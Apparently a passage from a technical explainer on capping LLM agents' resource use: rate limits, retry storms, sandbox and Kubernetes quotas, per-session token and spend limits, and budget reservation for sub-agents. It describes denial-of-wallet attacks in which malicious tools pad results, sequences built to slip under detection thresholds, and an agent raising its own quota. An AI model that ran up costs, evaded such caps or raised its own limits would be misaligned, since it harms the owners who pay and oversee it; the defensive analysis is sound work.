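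Some limits also change with traffic. When demand strains the capacity its customers share, Microsoft may lower a deployment's effective limit, usually for a few hours at most. An attacker who floods a public agent might trigger such a reduction, so refusals could continue after the flood ends. OpenAI can refuse requests from a customer whose traffic grows too quickly, even if that traffic stays within the normal limits. It recommends that customers using more than a million input tokens a minute increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a legitimate service that suddenly becomes popular would need about an hour to grow fivefold.

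### Retry storms

Programs that receive a 429 error usually retry, and careless retries can prolong an overload. At OpenAI and Microsoft, failed requests count towards the limit, so an agent that constantly resends a request can keep itself locked out.

A retry storm occurs when many programs resend failed requests at the same time. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a minute and normally receives 800. After a brief fault, each agent sends its request three times within a minute, so the server receives 2,400 requests and has to refuse most of them. The refusals lead to more retries, so the overload can outlast the fault. An attacker may need to flood the server only long enough to start this cycle.

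Retries in different layers of software multiply. Microsoft warns that its standard client library retries twice by default, for up to three attempts in total. If the host also makes six attempts, one model call can lead to 18 requests. Microsoft and OpenAI advise developers to turn off one layer of retries or count both layers towards a single total.

The usual remedy is exponential backoff with jitter, in which a program doubles its delay after each failure and adds a random amount. Without the random amount, 1,000 agents all told to wait 30 seconds would return at the same moment. If each adds a random delay of up to 20 seconds, about 50 return per second. AWS suggests a first delay of about one second and at most six attempts. The five doubling delays between attempts total about 31 seconds, so an agent that follows this advice fails during a longer outage unless the host saves the task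 for later. Honest users who back off wait somewhat longer than they would if only they retried immediately.

Anthropic also returns code 429 when a customer reaches the monthly spending cap. That response gives no waiting time, and every retry fails until access resumes, so a host should read the detailed error message before retrying.

### Reserved capacity and priority classes

A customer who can't accept rejected requests can pay for reserved capacity. Microsoft, for example, sells a fixed amount of processing that other customers' traffic does not affect. The customer pays for this capacity even when it is idle, and their own agents can still use all of it.

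Priority classes cost less because they use shared machines, on which urgent requests go first. They offer only limited protection against problems within the customer's own organisation. Google's priority requests have a separate limit, by default 30% of the standard one, but also count towards the project's overall limit. In August 2025, Anthropic's Priority Tier similarly declined priority requests that would exceed the regular limits. A runaway agent on the standard tier could therefore use up the allowance that urgent requests also need, so the organisation still has to give that agent a lower limit of its own.

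An operator who runs the model server can set priorities directly. Under strict priority, a steady stream of urgent requests could block everything else indefinitely. Weighted fair scheduling prevents this. With weights of 4 and 1, urgent work gets 80% of a busy server and background work gets 20%, and either can use the whole server when the other has nothing waiting. Users would still have an incentive to label all their work urgent, so the operator has to decide who may use the urgent class. An honest user with a large background job will wait longer whenever the server is busy.

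## Quotas, spending caps and isolation

A rate limit controls how fast an agent uses resources, but not how much it uses in total. At Claude Fable 5.2 prices, the earlier limit of 100,000 output tokens a minute still lets an agent spend $5,760 a day. A quota limits the total. Operators can set one on a sandbox's memory and disk space, on the cost of an agent session, or on the spending of a whole account. They usually need all three, because a sandbox with very little memory can still call an expensive model all night.

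### What happens when a sandbox reaches its limit

On Linux, operators can limit a sandbox with a control group, a set of processes whose combined resource use the kernel can measure and restrict. The limits on processor time, memory and disk speed are off by default, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*.

The operator limits processor time by setting an allowance for each short period. A group allowed 200 milliseconds of processor time in every 100-millisecond period can keep two processors busy. When the group uses up its allowance, the kernel pauses it until the next period. The agent's test suite then takes longer but doesn't fail unless it hits a timeout.

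Memory is harder to limit because a program can't wait its turn for memory it is already using. The kernel therefore offers a soft and a hard limit. Above the soft limit, it slows the group down and tries to free memory but never kills anything, which gives a supervising program time to add memory or end the task. At the hard limit, if the kernel can't free enough memory, it kills a process inside the group and leaves other groups alone. It may kill only one of the agent's processes and leave the rest in a broken state, so the kernel also has a setting to kill the whole group.

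The disk limit covers how fast a group reads and writes, not how much space it fills. A program limited to 10 MB a second would still fill a 10 GB disk in about 17 minutes. To stop the endless downloads that Luo and colleagues found in open-source agents, the operator also has to limit disk space, for example by giving each sandbox its own small volume.

| Resource | At the limit | What the agent notices |
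|---|---|---|
| Processor time | The kernel pauses the sandbox briefly | Commands run slowly |
| Memory (soft limit) | The kernel slows the sandbox and frees memory | Commands run very slowly |
| Memory (hard limit) | The kernel kills one or all processes | A command dies, often without a clear reason |
| Number of processes | The kernel refuses to start more | New commands fail |
| Disk space | Writes fail | Downloads and logs are incomplete |

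A sandbox needs a limit on each resource, because a program can exhaust one while hardly using the others. Control groups also help with programs that keep running after a timeout, because the kernel can kill every process in a group with one instruction, even while those processes are starting new ones.

Memory limits are hard to set because sandboxes vary widely in how much they use. The typical sandbox that Chang and colleagues measured peaked at 0.8 GB, but one session reached 28 GB. A 4 GB limit would be generous for the typical sandbox but would have ended that session. With a 28 GB limit, 20 typical sandboxes would use 16 GB of a 64 GB machine, but three sessions that reached the limit at once would need 84 GB.

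### Dividing a cluster between teams

Many companies run sandboxes with Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes' *Policies* explains that containers can use unlimited computing resources by default. An administrator can divide the cluster into namespaces, one for each team or service, and give each a quota. For example, on a cluster with 32 GB of memory and 16 processor cores, one team might get 20 GB and 10 cores and another 10 GB and 4 cores, with the rest held in reserve. Quotas can also cover GPUs, storage and the number of scheduled jobs.

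When a new container would exceed the quota, Kubernetes refuses to create it and returns an error. Lowering the quota during an attack doesn't stop containers that are already running, so the administrator has to end them separately. The quota counts the resources that containers request, not what they use, so if an agent reserves four GPUs and leaves them idle, all four still count toward the quota.

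A namespace quota alone lets one sandbox take a team's whole share. Administrators can prevent this by also setting default and maximum resource limits for each container. They should also restrict who can change or delete a quota, as Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* advises. Otherwise, an agent with broad administrative rights could raise its own limit.

A hard limit on the number of processes works better than periodic checks. In an example from Kubernetes, a machine supports 262,144 processes and runs fewer than 250 pods (groups of containers). If each pod is limited to 1,000 processes, no pod can bring down the machine. Kubernetes can also periodically check the number of free process slots and remove a pod that uses too many, but a fast-growing program can exhaust them between checks. A program that doubled its processes every tenth of a second would go from one to 262,144 in 1.8 seconds.

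### Four limits on an agent session

Machine quotas don't limit what an agent spends on model calls. In *Persistent Billable State*, the study of padded tool results, Zhang and colleagues propose four limits for this, which they call D1 to D4. The host checks them after a tool returns its result and before it sends that result to the model. They come in three preset strengths:

| Limit | What the host measures | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
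|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: prompt size | Input tokens in one turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| | Input tokens in the session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| D2: context growth | Input tokens added since the previous call | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| D3: repeated calls | Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| | Tool calls in one turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| | Tool calls in the session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
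| D4: total spend | Cost of the session so far | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

D2 has a second condition to catch a sudden jump in a short conversation. If p₁ is the size of the first prompt and Δ is the growth since the previous call, the moderate version stops the session when

Δ > 10,000, or Δ > 3 × p₁ and Δ > 2,000

The complete procedure for each turn is:

1. Shorten or summarise old tool results, if the host does so, and assemble the next input.
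2. Count its tokens and check D1 and D2.
3. Check the number of tool calls against D3 and the money spent against D4.
4. If any limit has tripped, end the session without calling the model.
5. Otherwise make the call and add the provider's reported usage to the totals.

The earlier example had a 2,000-token prompt and a 5,000-token result after each call. With the moderate settings, D2 never trips, because 5,000 tokens is below 10,000 and only 2.5 times the first prompt. D1 trips before the fifth call, whose input would be 22,000 tokens. D3 allows the fifth call but trips before the sixth.

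When D4 blocks a call depends on the price. At an illustrative $2 per million input tokens, ignoring output and caching, the first four calls cost 7.6 cents in total, and the fifth adds 4.4 cents to make 12 cents. D4 counts only money already spent, so by itself it would allow the fifth call and block the sixth. A host that also counts the expected cost of the next call would stop before the fifth, at 7.6 cents. Either rule would stop the calls well before the twentieth, when the total would reach $1.98.

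But an agent that reads twenty long documents for a legitimate task would produce the same numbers as in this example, and the limits would stop it too.

### How the four limits performed

Zhang and colleagues first replayed 41 recorded attacks against each of the three presets, and the limits stopped every attack each time. D2 accounted for most of the protection. In one comparison without it, the limits caught most types of attack two to four turns later, and the attacks ran up 4 to 15 times as much cost.

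These recordings could not change in response to the defence, and the attacks in them were not designed to avoid it. The researchers therefore constructed seven sequences with full knowledge of the moderate thresholds, most of them designed to avoid D2. One grew by 9,999 tokens a turn, just under the limit of 10,000. The most expensive reached 10.5 cents before a limit stopped it. This test was also offline, so it doesn't show how a real model would respond to such an attack.

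In live tests, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions before the next model call. The other two ended earlier because they exceeded a limit on message size. In a separate setup with MCP software and a Mistral model, the limits blocked all 10 attack sessions, and the agent completed all 20 harmless tasks.

All 20 harmless tasks succeeded, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the limits don't stop legitimate work. Even if the limits wrongly stopped 14% of such tasks, 20 successes in a row would still happen about one time in 20. Each task also had only four steps, too few to exceed the moderate limit on consecutive tool turns. That limit interrupted all 60 of the longer workflows, which had 8 to 12 steps, always at the sixth turn.

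The researchers then changed D3 to account for the growth of the history. The new version interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and the full set of limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. However, they had used the same 60 workflows to design the change, and D4 still stopped seven of those workflows. A rule based on growth may also miss short, truthful status messages like those in OverServe, which add little to the history. In the test by Yu and colleagues that ran to 200 calls instead of 5, a limit of 15 calls would have held the increase to threefold.

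### Why the check must come before the call

A host that checks the cost only after each call can overspend by one call. Khan (2026) tested this in *Token Budgets* with an agent in a retry loop and a 2-cent cap. Three popular frameworks limited the number of steps or turns, and two other tools added up the cost after each call. All five setups exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. Khan's own program, which reserved the highest expected cost before each call, never exceeded it. The runs were nearly identical because the model's randomness was set to zero, so 30 runs are hardly better evidence than one. But Khan's program also stayed within its caps in another 160 runs with varied randomness.

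The rule is to make a call only if

money spent + money reserved for calls in progress + highest possible cost of this call ≤ cap

When the call finishes, the host replaces the reservation with the actual cost. This doesn't require a special programming language. In a test with a single agent, a four-line Python counter worked as well as Khan's program.

As with token quotas, reservations are often far too large. At Claude Fable 5.2 prices, a call with 10,000 input tokens and a maximum of 32,000 output tokens needs a reservation of $1.36. If the answer takes 500 tokens, the call costs 10 cents. Lowering the maximum to 2,000 tokens reduces the reservation to 16 cents but cuts off longer answers.

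Khan saw this effect in a trial with a $0.05 cap and 40 small tasks. The program completed 22 tasks and refused 18, although it had spent only $0.0404. At the average cost per task, the remaining money would have paid for about five more. Asking the provider to count the input tokens first makes the estimate much tighter, but in Khan's tests it added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

Khan excludes reasoning models from the guarantee because a provider may bill for hidden reasoning beyond the maximum answer length, so the charge can exceed the reservation. An attacker could exploit this with a decoy puzzle. For these models, Khan recommends using the provider's own limits on reasoning, with the host's budget as a second layer.

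### Sub-agents and parallel calls

When an agent divides a job among sub-agents that run at the same time and share a budget, each may check the budget before any of the others has recorded its spending. Khan tested three sub-agents with a shared cap of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent and each call cost 23 units. In all 30 runs, all three sub-agents saw an unspent budget and went ahead, spending 69 units in total.

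A lock fixes the problem by letting only one sub-agent check and reserve money at a time. The total then never exceeded the cap, but only one of the three calls went through, because each call needed a reservation of 31 units and two reservations would have exceeded the cap at 62. If the host had made the second sub-agent wait instead of refusing it, that call could have run after the first finished, because 23 + 31 = 54, which is within the cap.

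The host can also give each sub-agent a separate budget, which prevents sub-agents from using up each other's share but can leave every share too small to use. With 20 units each, none of the three sub-agents could reserve the 31 it needed, so no work got done. When Khan raised the total to 100, each got 33 and all three finished, using 69 units in total.

In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) require the budgets of all sub-agents to add up to no more than the parent's. They suggest keeping 10 to 15% in reserve and returning any unused sub-agent budget to a common pool. In 50 trials, the allocations never exceeded the total. However, one sub-agent used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000, because their program checks usage only after each action.

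Sub-agents may create sub-agents of their own, so *Agent libOS* counts all resource use against the process responsible and every process above it. An agent therefore can't get around its limit by delegating the work.

### Account caps, alerts and late bills

A spending cap on each session doesn't limit total spending, because someone who controls a public chatbot's input can open as many sessions as the site allows. In the earlier example, a company with 100,000 attacked tasks a day stood to lose $82,000 a day. A cap of 10 cents per task would cut the loss to about $10,000 a day, which is still ruinous for many companies. The company therefore also needs caps for each customer, each service and the whole account.

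A spending cap can stop runaway agents without anyone having to intervene. Ye and Tan cite an account of a company where two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. That is about $4,300 a day if the spending was steady, so a daily cap of $1,000 would have stopped the agents within six hours. An alert might also have worked, but only if somebody had read it and known which agents to stop.

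Both alerts and caps depend on up-to-date spending figures. In the Reddit case described earlier, a thief spent $82,000 in 48 hours, or about $1,700 an hour. If billing data arrived six hours late, a cap based on it would let the thief spend about $10,000 past the limit. The host can avoid most of this delay by adding up the cost of its own calls. But that total leaves out calls that a thief makes elsewhere with a stolen key, so the provider also has to enforce a cap.

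Providers enforce spending limits differently. Anthropic's monthly cap stops further requests, while Google's limit of $10 in any 10 minutes still permits $1,440 a day. Khan reports that Amazon Bedrock can revoke access when spending crosses a threshold, but that this control can't limit individual agents within a session or total spending across several providers.

Published guidance does not always require a cap. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, lists five controls in *Denial of Wallet via token-expensive or unthrottled agentic calls*. They include rate limits, monitoring and alerts on unusual spending, but none explicitly requires work to stop at a set total. A company could implement all five and still pay for a runaway agent until someone responds to an alert.

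Khan collected 63 budget overruns from the public records of 21 software projects. In every case, at least one user had paid before any limit took effect. One user lost about $2,150, and another spent $235 in four days because of a fault in Claude Code. But Khan searched for failures, and users have no reason to report a cap that works, so the collection shows that overruns recur in many projects but doesn't show how often caps fail.

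### Why the host has to enforce the limits

Only the host has access to the task, the remaining budget and what is about to be sent to the model. A tool server has only the requests it receives. The provider receives the tokens but usually can't tell whether a long document is necessary. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that the host must enforce session limits. The maintainers of MCP's Python SDK took the same position when they closed the report mentioned earlier.

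Tool servers rarely set their own usage limits. In the audit mentioned earlier, only 17 of 95 public MCP repositories had a working limit, only one limited cost, and none had all four kinds of limit. Zhang and colleagues chose the repositories at random and searched all their code, but the sample is small, so the true share with a working limit could plausibly be from 12% to 27%.

The audit may miss limits that operators add when they install a server. The other 78 projects aren't necessarily defective, since a small calculator tool, for example, has no obvious reason to track its users' bills. For agent builders, the result mainly means that a typical MCP server doesn't come with spending protection.

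Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks, which provide much of the host's software. All could limit steps and time, and nearly all could limit tokens, but none had a built-in budget in money. A developer who sets only a step limit can still get a large bill because the cost of a step varies widely. In one of Khan's tests, agents with step limits reached almost 14 times the intended spending cap.

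A program outside the model has to stop the work when the budget runs out, even if the prompt also asks the agent to be economical. Ye and Tan note that models often exceed a tight budget stated in a prompt.

### A smaller bill and an unfinished task

When a cap stops an agent, the owner has usually paid for work that produced no result. Zhang and colleagues tested an agent on 24 ten-step workflows. With a fixed cap of 10 cents, it completed 13 workflows. The cap interrupted nine others, each after the ninth step.

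The researchers also tried a cap that rose to 13 cents and then 16 cents as the agent made progress. The host had to verify the progress itself, because an attacker could make the agent or a tool report false progress. With this cap, the agent completed 22 of the 24 tasks. The average session cost more, 11.3 cents instead of 9.9, but each completed task cost less, about 12 cents instead of 18.

This comparison doesn't show that checking progress helped, because the second cap was also higher. A fixed cap of 16 cents might have done just as well. Caching also affected the result, since eight of the nine interruptions occurred when the fixed-cap version ran first and could reuse less cached text.

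Ye and Tan report a similar trade-off with 70 programming problems. A limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision reduced average token use by 90%, compared with no token limit and up to six rounds. The number of solved problems fell from 42 to 37. This difference could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. Token use varied so widely among the unlimited runs that a few very long ones probably account for much of the reduction. A looser limit might have stopped those runs while allowing more tokens for legitimate work.

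As with rate limits, an attacker can exploit a spending cap to cause an outage. If a malicious tool can push every session to its 10-cent cap, the company's bill stays small but none of its tasks finish. Similarly, an attacker who uses up an account's $3,000 monthly cap on the first day stops the service for the rest of the month. Splitting the cap into $100 a day limits the outage to one day at a time, but a legitimate surge in demand could also use up the daily amount. Separate caps for each customer contain the damage better, unless the attacker uses many accounts.

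The host can make an interruption less disruptive by saving the agent's work and asking the owner whether to continue. It can also warn the agent before it reaches the cap and reserve some of the budget for an orderly finish. These precautions matter most when the agent is changing data, since a half-completed transfer of customer records may be worse than one that never started.

### Fixed caps and caps based on normal use

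A fixed cap is easy to understand and works immediately, but agents do very different kinds of work. The software repair described earlier used about 55 times as much energy as an easy problem. If a single cap is high enough to allow the repair, an attacker can waste a lot of resources on the easy problem before reaching the cap. Setting a separate cap for each type of task solves much of this problem.

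A cap can also adjust to normal behaviour. D2 partly does this by comparing growth with the size of the session's first prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared a slightly modified D2 with a fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens per prompt. Both stopped all six types of attack, and neither interrupted any of 1,050 harmless runs. The modified D2 acted after an average of 2.3 turns and let through about 5% of the attack's cost, while the ceiling acted after an average of 4.7 turns and let through about 26%. The original D2 interrupted two of the harmless runs, both with unusually short first prompts. The fixed ceiling is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who wants one simple rule and can accept a somewhat larger loss.

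An operator could base a cap on past sessions, for example by stopping any session that costs more than 99% of earlier ones of the same type. This would interrupt about one in every hundred honest sessions, or 1,000 a day for a company that runs 100,000. That threshold would work better as an alert, with the cap set several times higher. A new type of task has no past sessions to base a cap on, and an attacker can slowly raise the average until an expensive session looks normal, so the operator also needs a fixed maximum that past use can't raise.
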